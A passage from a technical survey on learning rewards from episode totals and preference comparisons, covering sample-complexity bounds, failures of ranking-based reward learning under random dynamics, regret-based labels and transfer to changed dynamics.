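The proof must rule out errors in the fitted rewards that cancel along the recorded trajectories but not along new ones. The Markov property makes this possible. What happens after a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so the recorded episodes through a frequently visited state combine many beginnings with many endings. If the error accumulated before that state varied between beginnings, the endings could not always cancel it, and some fitted totals would be wrong. A good fit to the totals therefore requires the error before the state to be nearly constant and the error after it to be nearly the negative of that constant.

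The least-squares fit on the running example showed this pattern, with errors of −0.5 at the first stage and +0.5 at the second.

States that break the pattern must be rare in the data, and under $\pi$ they are at most $C(\pi)$ times as common. If $f(\tau)$ is the error in the fitted return of a trajectory, Jia and colleagues show that, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)^2] \le T^3\, C(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2].$$

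Coverage of steps is no better than coverage of trajectories if each state can be reached in only one way. When a language model writes text, for example, the state is usually all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole trajectory.

Jia and colleagues also consider a learner that can return to a given step and play out the rest of the episode. It can estimate how good an action is from the outcomes that follow, but it has to choose the right quantity to use as a reward. The advantage function of any fixed policy works, because its expected total under another policy equals the difference between the two policies' expected returns. Using Q-values as rewards can favor the worse choice. Suppose going left earns 0 and then 2, while going right earns 3 and then 0. The Q-values add up to 2 + 2 = 4 on the left and 3 + 0 = 3 on the right, so left looks better only because the later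 2 is counted twice.

### The cost of seeing only a total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how the number of trajectories must grow with their length $T$. They assume that each per-step reward lies between 0 and 1, and that each trajectory has one label $Y$ between 0 and $T$ whose average is the trajectory's return.

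Their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), alternates between judging the current policy and improving it. To judge policy $\pi_k$, it chooses a reward function $r$ and a Q-function $f$ together by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i,t}\big(f(s^i_t,\pi_k)-f(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big) + \beta\,\text{BE}(r,f) + \beta\,\frac1n\sum_i\Big(Y_i-\sum_t r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\Big)^2 .$$

The first term estimates how much better the current policy is than the recorded actions, where $f(s,\pi_k)$ is the average of $f$ over the policy's choices in state $s$. The second term, the Bellman error, measures how far each Q-value is from the reward for that step plus the expected value of the next step. The last term is the usual squared error of return regression. The number $\beta$ sets how closely $r$ and $f$ must fit the data.

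Minimising the first term makes the algorithm pessimistic, because it favours an explanation that fits the data well but gives the current policy a low estimated value. An offline learner needs this pessimism because it can't try an overrated action and discover the mistake. OPAC then makes actions with high Q-values more likely and repeats the process. At the end, it picks one of its policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

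Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that OPAC returns. If the candidate functions include suitable rewards and Q-values, and OPAC runs for enough rounds, then up to constants and logarithms

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le T^2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/n}.$$

Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best return therefore takes about $T^4 C(\pi^*)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Only the best policy needs good coverage.

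Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $T^4$ in general. Their hard case is a chain with one state per step and two actions. The agent always moves on to the next state, so there are no dynamics to learn. At each step, one action earns a small amount $\Delta$ more than the other. The behaviour policy chooses at random, so coverage is good. The label is $T$ with probability equal to the return divided by $T$, and 0 otherwise.

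Two of the four powers of $T$ come from the precision the learner needs, and the other two come from the noise in the label. Choosing badly at a fixed fraction of the steps lowers the return by about $T\Delta$, so the learner must detect differences as small as $\varepsilon/T$. If it saw a noisy reward of 0 or 1 at each step, this would take about $T^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. But the label has a standard deviation of about $T/2$, compared with $1/2$ for a single reward, so averaging out the noise takes $T^2$ times as many trajectories, or about $T^4/\varepsilon^2$.

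On this chain, then, the penalty for seeing only the label is $T^2$. The single factor of $T$ that Ren and Xie report comes from a comparison of worst cases: an earlier lower bound for offline learning with per-step rewards is of order $T^3/\varepsilon^2$, and it covers tasks with more difficult dynamics than the chain. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the two worst cases compare as follows:

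| Steps per episode | Allowed shortfall | Per-step rewards, $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ | One label per episode, $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 point (10% of the maximum) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 points (10% of the maximum) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 point (1% of the maximum) | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The number of trajectories needed depends heavily on the noise in the label. A label of 0 or $T$ is a win-or-lose outcome multiplied by $T$. If the label were the sum of independent 0-or-1 rewards, its standard deviation would be about $\sqrt T/2$, and the chain would take about $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. If it were the exact return, the learner could solve for all the differences after slightly more than $T$ varied episodes. The bound of order $T^4$ is therefore a poor guide to simulated tasks in which the environment adds up the rewards without error, as in most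 experiments on return regression.

### The same bound for preferences

Ren and Xie extend OPAC to preferences by replacing the squared error with the Bradley–Terry loss. The data are now $n$ independent pairs of trajectories. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, with each difference in return multiplied by a number $\gamma$ that says how sensitive the judge is to such differences. The rest of the algorithm stays the same and uses all $2n$ trajectories without their labels. The new bound, again up to constants and logarithms, is

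$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{1+\frac1\alpha}\left(T^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{c\,T\,C(\pi^*)}{n}}\right).$$

The leading term has the same form as before, so in this sense comparisons can replace scores. But the constants $\alpha$ and $c$ depend on $\gamma$ and on the range of possible returns, which here runs from 0 to $T$. The constant $c$ does little harm because it grows only about in proportion to $\gamma T$. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much a comparison reveals about the size of a gap in the worst case, when the two returns are as far apart as possible. Its definition simplifies to

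$$\frac1\alpha = \frac{8\cosh^2(\gamma T/2)}{\gamma^2},$$

which grows roughly like $e^{\gamma T}$ once $\gamma T$ is large. The number of pairs that the bound requires is multiplied by $1+1/\alpha$:

| Sensitivity of the judge | Multiplier for 10 steps | Multiplier for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.01$ | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| $\gamma = 0.1$ | 1,000 | 4.4 million |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 44,000 | $5\times10^{43}$ |

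A judge answers almost at random when its sensitivity $\gamma$ is low and almost always picks the better trajectory, whatever the gap, when $\gamma$ is high. The multiplier is smallest, at about $4.6\,T^2$, when $\gamma$ is about $2.4/T$. The leading rate therefore holds only if the episode length and the judge's sensitivity are treated as fixed. As episodes get longer, the number of trajectories needed grows at least like $T^6$ instead of $T^4$.

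Jia and colleagues prove a similar theorem in which the error contains the factor $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return. They regard such exponential growth as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. But both theorems give upper bounds that allow for the largest possible gap in returns in every pair. Many real pairs have similar returns, and comparing those is much more informative than comparing pairs with very large gaps. On the chain, for example, no two returns differ by more than $T\Delta$.

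### When the labels come from recorded scores

Outcome-derived preferences usually don't satisfy the premise of this theorem, because a program that compares fixed scores makes no mistakes. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter like $\gamma$ for how deliberate a rater is. The rater chooses at random when the parameter is zero and always chooses the trajectory with the higher score in the limit as the parameter goes to infinity, which is the case of noiseless labels.

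In Ren and Xie's bound, the multiplier for 10-step episodes rises from 44,000 at $\gamma = 1$ to about 240 million at $\gamma = 2$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ increases. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for noiseless labels like those in SORS, which ranks episodes by their scores. Its proof bounds the error in the differences between returns, and these labels don't show how large those differences are.

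Accurate labels can help an agent learn a better policy. Agnihotri and colleagues study an agent that starts from a fixed set of comparisons and then collects more. They find that its final policy improves with the rater's competence, which combines deliberateness with knowledge of the true reward. Better labels rank trajectories more reliably, and a good ranking can be enough to find a good policy. No theorem gives the number of noiseless comparisons this takes.

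The premise is closer to true when the scores are noisy. On the chain from the lower bound, suppose each episode's label is either 0 or $T$, and a program compares the labels of two episodes. About half of the pairs tie. In the rest, the winning probabilities are all close to one half, so the odds nearly follow a Bradley–Terry model with $\gamma = 4/T$, and the theorem applies approximately to those pairs.

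The sample size in the theorem is also the number of independent pairs, and a thousand episodes make only 500 pairs that share no episode. Reusing episodes in many pairs, as SORS does, may help in practice, but the theorem does not account for any benefit from it.

A learner that has the scores can also regress on them directly. The regression theorem requires only that the labels be correct on average and the rewards have the assumed form, and it has no exponential constant. The available theory therefore favours regression if the scale of the scores is meaningful.

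### Outcomes that require every step to succeed

So far the outcome has been a sum, at least on average. Ren and Xie also study outcomes that combine the per-step rewards in other ways, and they show that some of these make learning practically impossible. In the all-success outcome, every per-step reward is 0 or 1 and the outcome is their product:

$$Y = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t).$$

A single failed step therefore gives 0, as when one wrong step invalidates a proof.

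The hard case is again a chain with two actions per step. One action at each step is correct, and the behaviour policy chooses at random. The best policy always succeeds, but for any learner there is a version of the task in which its expected shortfall is at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n\,2^{1-T}\big).$$

A learner needs more than $2^{T-2}$ trajectories of $T$ steps to guarantee an expected shortfall below 1/8. This bound is 256 trajectories for 10 steps, about 262,000 for 20 and about 268 million for 30, even though the coverage coefficient is only 2 in each case.

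The task resembles opening a combination lock. A failed attempt rules out one combination but doesn't show which digits were right. When the outcome is a sum, it is as if the lock showed the number of correct digits, so a short series of attempts would reveal the combination. With per-step rewards, a single attempt would be enough, because wherever the reward is 0, the other action is correct.

Ranking the episodes doesn't help, because all the failures tie. Taking logarithms doesn't help either, because it turns a product into a sum only if every factor is positive.

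The lower bound applies to learners that have to start from random behaviour, and better data can help a lot. If the behaviour policy chose the correct action 95% of the time, it would complete a 20-step task in about 36% of episodes instead of one in a million. Successes and failures would then both be common, and comparing them would show which actions matter.

To separate the learnable cases from the hopeless ones, Ren and Xie define two coefficients. Let $R(\tau;r)$ be the outcome of a trajectory under the per-step rewards $r$. The reward process coefficient compares the difference between two reward functions with the difference it makes to the outcomes:

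$$\kappa = \sup_{r\ne r'} \frac{\sum_t \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_t-r'_t)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]} .$$

If $\kappa$ is large, very different rewards can produce almost the same outcomes, so the data provide little evidence about which is right. On the all-success chain, $\kappa$ is at least $T\,2^{T-1}$, which is about 10 million for 20 steps.

The Bellman inverse coefficient, $\chi$, has the same numerator, but its denominator is the difference that the rewards make to the estimated values used in planning. When success requires completing every step, a change in the reward for one step matters only if the agent is likely to complete the remaining steps. If the probability of completing them is at least $v$ everywhere, $\chi$ is at most $1/v^2$. With a 50% chance of success at each of ten remaining steps, $1/v^2$ is about a million.

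When both coefficients grow only polynomially with the length of the episode, a generalised version of OPAC needs only polynomially many trajectories. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the rule for combining rewards, and that the outcome from each step onward depends linearly on the outcome of the steps after it. Several common rules give different results:

| Outcome | Consequence for learning |
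|---|---|
| Sum of the rewards | $\chi = 1$, and the bound for ordinary OPAC applies. |
| Success at every step | $\kappa$ and $\chi$ can both grow exponentially. |
| Sum up to the first reward that is not positive | The theorem does not apply. Earning 1, 1 and −1 and then stopping gives the same outcome as earning 0.1 ten times. |
| Highest single reward | The theorem does not apply, and $\kappa$ can be infinite. If the last step always earns the most, the outcome reveals nothing about earlier steps. |

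For sums, $\kappa$ would be infinite by its definition, because shifting reward from one stage to another, as in the running example, changes the per-step rewards without changing any return. Ren and Xie's separate argument for sums works because planning needs accurate returns rather than accurate rewards for every step. It gives the same bound as if $\kappa$ were 1.

### Collecting the data while learning

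An online learner doesn't depend on someone else's coverage, but it has to find the informative trajectories itself. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty of this with coverability, the coverage coefficient of the best possible data set:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi}\ C(\pi).$$

The minimum is over all ways of distributing the data across states and actions at each step. On the two-action chain, the minimum is 2 because splitting the data evenly between the actions covers every policy.

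Their algorithm resembles OPAC but uses optimism instead of pessimism. It chooses the Q-function and reward function that predict the highest return while still fitting the observed totals, and then acts on them. If the prediction is too high, the new episodes will provide data to correct it. In each round, the agent runs $T$ episodes. It follows the new policy for the first step of the first episode, the first two steps of the second, and so on, using a fixed reference policy for any remaining steps in each episode.

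With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs about $C_{\text{cov}}T^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, apart from a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. This bound is within a factor of about $T$ of a standard guarantee for per-step rewards. On Ren and Xie's scale, where returns run up to $T$, the same bound is of order $T^5/\varepsilon^2$, so the $T^3$ is not directly comparable with their $T^4$.

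The algorithm has to fit the reward and the Q-function together. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that first fits a reward to the totals and then explores using that reward can get stuck, because a wrong reward can lead it to a region where new episodes contain no information about the mistake. In the worst case, it never recovers. Practical methods such as SORS separate the two steps. The result doesn't mean that they usually fail, but they need another source of exploration, such as the random actions in SAC.

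If the dynamics are deterministic, the learner doesn't need a separate reward function. The reward for a step is then exactly the optimal Q-value of that step minus the optimal value of the next state, so the learner can fit Q-values directly to the totals:

$$\min_Q \sum_i\Big(Y_i - \sum_t \big[Q(s^i_t,a^i_t) - \max_{a} Q(s^i_{t+1},a)\big]\Big)^2 ,$$

where the value after the last step is zero. In the running example, A has a Q-value of 4 and the state after it has a value of 1, which gives A its reward of 3. During exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus for a high value at the start. It is much easier to compute than the general method and runs only one episode per round, although its bound is worse by a factor of $T$.

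Chen and colleagues also extend the general algorithm to preferences. It compares each new trajectory with one from the reference policy and subtracts the reference policy's estimated return, because comparisons reveal only differences in return. The number of episodes grows with $T$ and $\varepsilon$ as before, with an additional constant that depends on the judge's sensitivity. They fix the range of returns at 1, so their result doesn't show the growth in the constant that Ren and Xie's does. The theorem also assumes Bradley–Terry labels.

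These results require good coverage. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks with known dynamics and rewards that depend on $d$ unknown numbers. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough when the learner sees per-step rewards. If it sees only each episode's total reward, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.

The proof shows that learning from the totals is as hard as a known search problem in which an action gets a reward only if it points close to an unknown direction. In a space with many dimensions, almost every action gets no reward, and no data set of moderate size covers all the possible directions. The episodes have only two steps, so their length can't be the cause of the difficulty. Per-step rewards provide a way to find the right direction, but adding the two rewards together removes it.

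## Why rankings can mislead when the environment is random

A learner that has seen every possible comparison can still learn the wrong policy if actions have random outcomes. For example, a robot may slip on a wet floor, and a language-model agent may get different replies to the same message. Memarian and colleagues proved that a learned reward that ranks all trajectories correctly keeps the optimal policies of the original reward, but their proof requires deterministic dynamics.

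### The guarantee for deterministic dynamics

Suppose two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ are order equivalent, meaning they rank all trajectories the same way, including ties. According to the theorem, they have the same optimal policies if the dynamics are deterministic.

Write $\mathcal T_{s,a}$ for the set of trajectories that start in state $s$ with action $a$, $G_r(\tau)$ for the return of a trajectory under $r$, and $Q^*_r$ for the Q-function of an optimal policy. The proof has four steps:

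1. With deterministic dynamics, the agent can follow any trajectory in $\mathcal T_{s,a}$ by choosing the right actions. The best it can do after action $a$ is therefore the best single trajectory:
$$Q^*_r(s,a) = \max_{\tau\in\mathcal T_{s,a}} G_r(\tau).$$
2. Action $a$ is optimal in state $s$ if no other action $b$ has a higher Q-value, which means that
$$\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T_{s,b}} G_r(\tau) \le \max_{\tau\in\mathcal T_{s,a}} G_r(\tau)\quad\text{for every } b.$$
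3. This inequality compares two trajectories, the best one that starts with $b$ and the best one that starts with $a$. Since $r'$ ranks trajectories in the same order, the inequality also holds for $G_{r'}$.
4. By the argument in step 1, the two maxima under $r'$ are Q-values under $r'$. Action $a$ is therefore optimal under $r'$ as well. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

Steps 1 and 4 require deterministic dynamics. If the dynamics are random, the agent chooses an action but not the trajectory that follows, so the action's Q-value is an average of the returns of several possible trajectories. Knowing how the trajectories rank isn't enough to rank these averages.

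The theorem's definition of order equivalence covers trajectories of any length from any state, but outcomes exist only for whole episodes. The definition, taken literally, therefore excludes some harmless rewards. For example, the least-squares fit to the running example gave D a reward of 0.5 and B −0.5, although their true rewards are equal, so it ranks the one-step trajectories D and B wrongly even though it ranks every whole episode correctly.

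A complete ranking of whole episodes is enough, because it also ranks the continuations from every state that an episode can reach, and the proof applies to those continuations. Suppose two episodes share their first $t$ steps, $h$, and then continue differently from the same state, with $\tau_1$ or $\tau_2$. Their returns are $G(h)+\gamma^t G(\tau_1)$ and $G(h)+\gamma^t G(\tau_2)$, so the episode with the better continuation has the higher return. The ranking gives no information about unreachable states, but the agent never visits them as long as the dynamics stay the same.

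The guarantee covers only optimal policies. An agent in training still acts partly at random, so its expected return is an average over several trajectories even in a deterministic environment. Two order-equivalent rewards can therefore rank two imperfect policies differently. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the order of all policies may be prudent, because practical algorithms often fail to find the best one. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

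### A safe choice and a gamble

A small change to the running example makes the guarantee fail. The agent now chooses once, at the start, between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always leads to A and then D. The gamble leads to A and then C with probability 0.7, and to B and then D with probability 0.3. The state records which action the agent chose, but the rewards still depend only on the place.

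| | A | B | C | D | Value of the safe action | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 |
| Learned reward | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1 |

The safe action is better under the true reward, but an agent trained on the learned reward gambles. The learned reward puts AC, AD, BC and BD in the correct order, with returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It also ranks the individual places correctly, so comparing shorter trajectories wouldn't expose the error.

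Let $p$ be the probability that the gamble leads to AC, and write $u = A - B$ and $v = C - D$ as before. Relative to BD, the return of AD is $u$ and the return of AC is $u+v$. The gamble is therefore better when

$$p\,(u+v) > u, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{u}{u+v}.$$

The threshold is 3/4 for the true reward and 2/3 for the learned one, so the two rewards disagree whenever $p$ is between 2/3 and 3/4. The six labels from the running example require only that $u > v > 0$, which allows any threshold between 1/2 and 1.

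Training is likely to produce the learned reward in this example, since fitting noiseless labels with the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the ratio of $u$ to $v$ towards 2:1. The limit on rewards in SORS led to a ratio of 5:3, which lowers the threshold to 0.625.

The agent loses only 0.2 points per episode from this mistake, but with other rewards the loss could be arbitrarily large. If the true reward for B were −100, the order of the four trajectories would stay the same, and so would the learned reward. The agent would still gamble, and would lose 27.2 points per episode on average.

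Regression on the exact scores recovers $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, so the learner chooses the safe action. A ranking is equally reliable if the outcome is only a win or a loss and the learner assigns equal returns to tied trajectories, since the learned return then equals the outcome up to scale and shift.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, explains the failure. A utility function gives each outcome a number. If the numbers only have to rank outcomes that are certain, any strictly increasing transformation of them works equally well, and the utility is called ordinal. Predicting choices between lotteries requires averaging the numbers, so the utility must be cardinal, which means that the only transformations that preserve every choice are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant.

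Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a cardinal utility exists if a person's choices between lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies their theorem to a designer who chooses between lotteries over prospects. A prospect is a state paired with the policy the agent will follow from it.

The other increasing transformations change the attitude to risk. Squaring the scores in the example turns 4, 3 and 0 into 16, 9 and 0. The gamble is then worth 11.2 on average and the safe action 9, so a designer who wants a high squared score should gamble. Taking square roots has the opposite effect and raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.87. All three designers would produce the same labels, so no method that uses only the labels can suit all of them. This failure occurs because rankings don't depend on the scale of the scores,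 which is also their main advantage over regression.

Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment. They name noiseless comparisons as an exception, because ordinal information alone is not enough when the environment is random.

Knox and colleagues give a counterexample with only one step. A safe action earns 0, while a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if the prize is 9. Winning ranks above the safe action and losing ranks below it in both cases, even though the better action changes. Credit assignment plays no part in this failure because the episode has only one step.

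### An experiment with risky cells

Knox and colleagues also tested the effect on random 5 × 5 grids. Each grid had one safe cell and either one, two or seven risky cells, and the episode ended when the agent entered any of them. The safe cell gave 50 points. A risky cell gave one of two amounts with equal probability, and every other move subtracted 1 point.

For each grid, the researchers generated 3,000 pairs of clips by choosing a starting cell and three actions at random. A program labelled the clip with the higher total reward as preferred, either without errors or with Bradley–Terry errors. The learner then fitted a reward to the labels using the Bradley–Terry loss. The last two columns give the number of grids, out of ten, on which the learned reward led to a near-optimal policy:

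| Risky cell pays | Average payment | Labels without errors | Labels with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 0 | 10 |

The first two settings are easy. When a risky cell gives a reward of 1 or −50, the safe cell's reward is higher than both, so the ranking is enough to choose correctly. When it gives 100 or −1, the average is within a point of the safe cell's 50, so either choice is nearly optimal. In the last two settings, the agent has to know how large the rewards are.

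Errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model can show how large a gap is, but only if the gap is small enough for errors to occur. Here, a clip that ends in the safe cell and one that ends in a risky cell differ by nearly 50 points or more, so the program almost never picks the wrong one. The success with errors in the last setting was therefore probably luck. A learned reward that happened to favour the safe cell would succeed there and fail when the prize was 1,000, which matches the results.

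The failures with error-free labels are more surprising because the learned reward failed in both of the last two settings. On any given grid, the clips have the same order in both settings but the best choice is the opposite, so one would expect a learned reward to be wrong in one and right in the other. This may be because training on error-free labels tends to space the outcomes evenly, which makes an even gamble look about as good as the safe cell. The agent would then go to whichever cell was closer, and would often choose badly in both settings.

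### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

A different kind of label led to near-optimal policies on all ten grids in all four settings. These labels compare the regret of two clips. In online learning, regret measured how much an agent lost over many episodes. Here, it is the total amount by which the actions in one clip fall short of the best available actions:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

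where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ belong to an optimal policy. The clip with less regret is preferred. In the example, the best choice at the start is worth 3 and the gamble is worth 2.8, so gambling has a regret of 0.2 whether it succeeds or not. A judge who compares regret prefers AD to AC, even though AC scored more.

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons by regret identify the optimal policies with any dynamics, even if the labels contain no errors. An optimal action has zero regret and every other action has positive regret, so the top-ranked clips are exactly those that contain only optimal actions. On 100 grids with deterministic dynamics, the difference between regret labels and labels based on total reward was much smaller. With 3,000 preferences, regret labels led to near-optimal policies on 96 grids and total-reward labels did so on 91.

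However, the judge must know $Q^*$, which is what the agent is trying to learn. A program that has only the final scores can't produce these labels, but a person who understands the task might. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from people who watched clips of a delivery game. Regret predicted these preferences better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.573 compared with 0.620, where guessing would give 0.693. But the game was deterministic, so the study could not test whether people ignore luck.

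Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, consider a third quantity, the change in expected return. It adds the rewards in a clip to the optimal value of its last state and subtracts the optimal value of its first state. With deterministic dynamics, this is simply the regret with the opposite sign. With random dynamics, it includes good and bad luck:

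| Episode | Return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action, AD | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful gamble, AC | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Failed gamble, BD | 0 | −3 | 0.2 |

Ranking whole episodes from the same starting state by the change in expected return gives the same order as ranking them by score, so it doesn't solve the problem.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question could make people judge by one quantity or the other. In their grid game, a vehicle that entered a tunnel came out of another one chosen at random, so entering was wise only far from the goal. Three groups of ten people compared pairs of paths. The first group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The second answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was intended to bring out regret. The third answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was intended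 to bring out the change in expected return.

Neither special question moved people's answers significantly towards the intended quantity. The question about which path to start with moved them significantly towards regret instead. Rewards learned from answers to that question, using the change in expected return, led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those from the neutral question. Results for the decision-making question were mixed. With groups this small, the study can't rule out moderate effects, but it gives little reason to think that changing the wording is enough.

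The researchers also suggest collecting both kinds of label, because each contains information that the other lacks. Comparing outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and comparing regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. In the running example, a regret label that puts AD above AC would mean that $u > 0.7(u+v)$, which rules out the misleading reward with $u = 2$ and $v = 1$.

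### Comparing averages and keeping the scores

A program with many scored episodes can compare policies by their average scores. Counting how often one policy beats the other isn't enough, because an episode with the gamble scores higher than a safe episode 70% of the time. But the gamble's score has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the program needs about 340 episodes to estimate its average with a standard error of 0.1, which is half the gap between the two choices' average scores.

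People can compare lotteries directly, without waiting for many episodes. The agreement measure of Muslimani and colleagues accepts rankings of lotteries as well as of single trajectories. On AC, AD and BD alone, the misleading reward gets a perfect score of 1. Adding the gamble to the ranking lowers this to 0.67, since one of the six pairs is now in the wrong order. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) starts from preferences between distributions over trajectories, without assuming a reward function. But people find it hard to take in a distribution over long trajectories.

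The alternative is to keep the size of the differences. A learner can still work with pairs but fit the difference between two scores:

$$\min_{\hat r}\ \sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big(\hat G(\tau_1) - \hat G(\tau_2) - (Y_1 - Y_2)\Big)^2 .$$

Whitfill and Slocum use this loss for language models, replacing $Y_1 - Y_2$ with the amount a person would pay for the better answer. They prove that, with enough data, the method always selects the best available model. Their labellers reported that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. The method assumes that one improvement worth five dollars is as good as five improvements worth one dollar each.

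A learner that uses recorded scores in this way is again sensitive to outliers and to the choice of scale. It also suits the designer only if the goal is a high average recorded score. If the goal were a high average squared score, regression on the ordinary scores would wrongly choose the safe action.

Using the learned function only as a shaping potential would also preserve the optimal policies when the dynamics are random. Memarian and colleagues rejected this option.

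### Partial trajectories and beliefs about what follows

Under certain conditions, comparisons of single trajectories can be enough after all. A person who sees part of a chess game judges it partly by what will probably happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, represent this by giving each partial trajectory a score, which they call the bootstrapped return:

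$$G(\tau) + V(s_T).$$

Here $G(\tau)$ is the total reward so far under a reward function $r$, and $V$ is the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The proof assumes that some reward function describes the judge's preferences between lotteries, and that the judge compares partial trajectories by imagining how each would continue. Under these assumptions, if $r$ and $V$ together reproduce all the judge's choices between partial trajectories, $r$ alone ranks all lotteries correctly. This holds even if the choices contain no errors.

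The result is consistent with the counterexample because the result relies on much longer trajectories. If a task continues indefinitely, the share of time spent in each state can serve as a probability. Suppose the running example restarted after every two steps. Seven rounds of AC and three of BD would earn 28 points, while ten rounds of AD would earn 30. The misleading reward reverses this order, with totals of 21 and 20, so a preference label for these two long trajectories would show that it is wrong. A learner that compares only single two-step episodes never gets such a label.

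The method also separates the judge's goals from the judge's beliefs. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that the gamble succeeds 80% of the time, and so values it at 3.2 and prefers it to the safe action. A learner that uses the true probability of 70% and interprets this choice as a comparison of regret would have to infer that C is worth more than 1.28 instead of 1. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by letting $V$ account for the mistaken belief, so $r$ stays correct.

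A test of the method used a 5 × 5 grid and two simulated judges with the same goal. One judge wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-step trajectories to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning took longer when the judge's estimates of future reward were larger. It was faster when both trajectories in a pair ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancelled.

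A finished episode has no future reward to estimate, so its bootstrapped return is just its return. This model therefore doesn't help a method such as SORS, which compares complete episodes, unless the method can also score unfinished ones.

### When the dynamics change

A separate problem arises when an agent uses a reward learned in a different environment. For example, a robot may train in simulation and then work on a real floor, or other agents in a shared environment may change their behaviour. The true reward stays the same, but different trajectories become possible or likely.

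A reward learned from rankings may work perfectly until the environment's probabilities change. Suppose a gamble succeeds with probability 0.6 during training. The gamble is then worth 2.4 under the true reward and 1.8 under the misleading one, and both rewards favour the safe action. If the probability later rises to 0.7, the misleading reward starts to favour the gamble. Regression on exact scores avoids this error because it recovers the correct threshold, which is that the gamble is better only when its probability of success exceeds 3/4.

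Regression has a similar weakness. In the running example, it gave A a reward of 2.5 and C a reward of 1.5, and these errors were harmless only because every episode visited one place from each stage. Suppose a new environment lets the agent visit either A once or C twice. Visiting A is better, with a true return of 3 compared with 2, but the fitted rewards give a return of 2.5 for A and 3 for C. The training episodes contained no evidence that the fitted rewards were wrong.

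Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. If the learner's data determine only the average reward of each action, they place no constraint on the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities change. In the gamble, a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure gives an average of 2.8 at the original probabilities, but so does a reward of 1 for success and 7 for failure. If success and failure become equally likely, the first gives an average of 2 and the second an average of 4, so the second would make the gamble look better than the safe action. Scores for individual episodes rule out this particular error, since successes and failures get separate scores.

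Rewards transfer more easily to new environments if they depend on features that mean the same thing there. Knox and colleagues learned rewards from people's preferences on one map of their delivery game and tested them on 100 other maps, where things such as coins and roadblocks had the same true rewards. With all or half of the preferences, rewards based on regret and rewards based on total return performed about equally well. When they divided the preferences into 5 or 20 smaller sets, the rewards based on total return failed about twice as often as those based on regret. The maps differed in layout, but movement followed the same rules on all of them.

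Including information about the dynamics in a learned reward can make learning much faster, although these results might suggest including as little of it as possible. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) trains part of the reward network to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action. This part learns from every step the agent takes, whereas the preference labels cover only a few clips. The network can then give similar rewards to actions with similar consequences.

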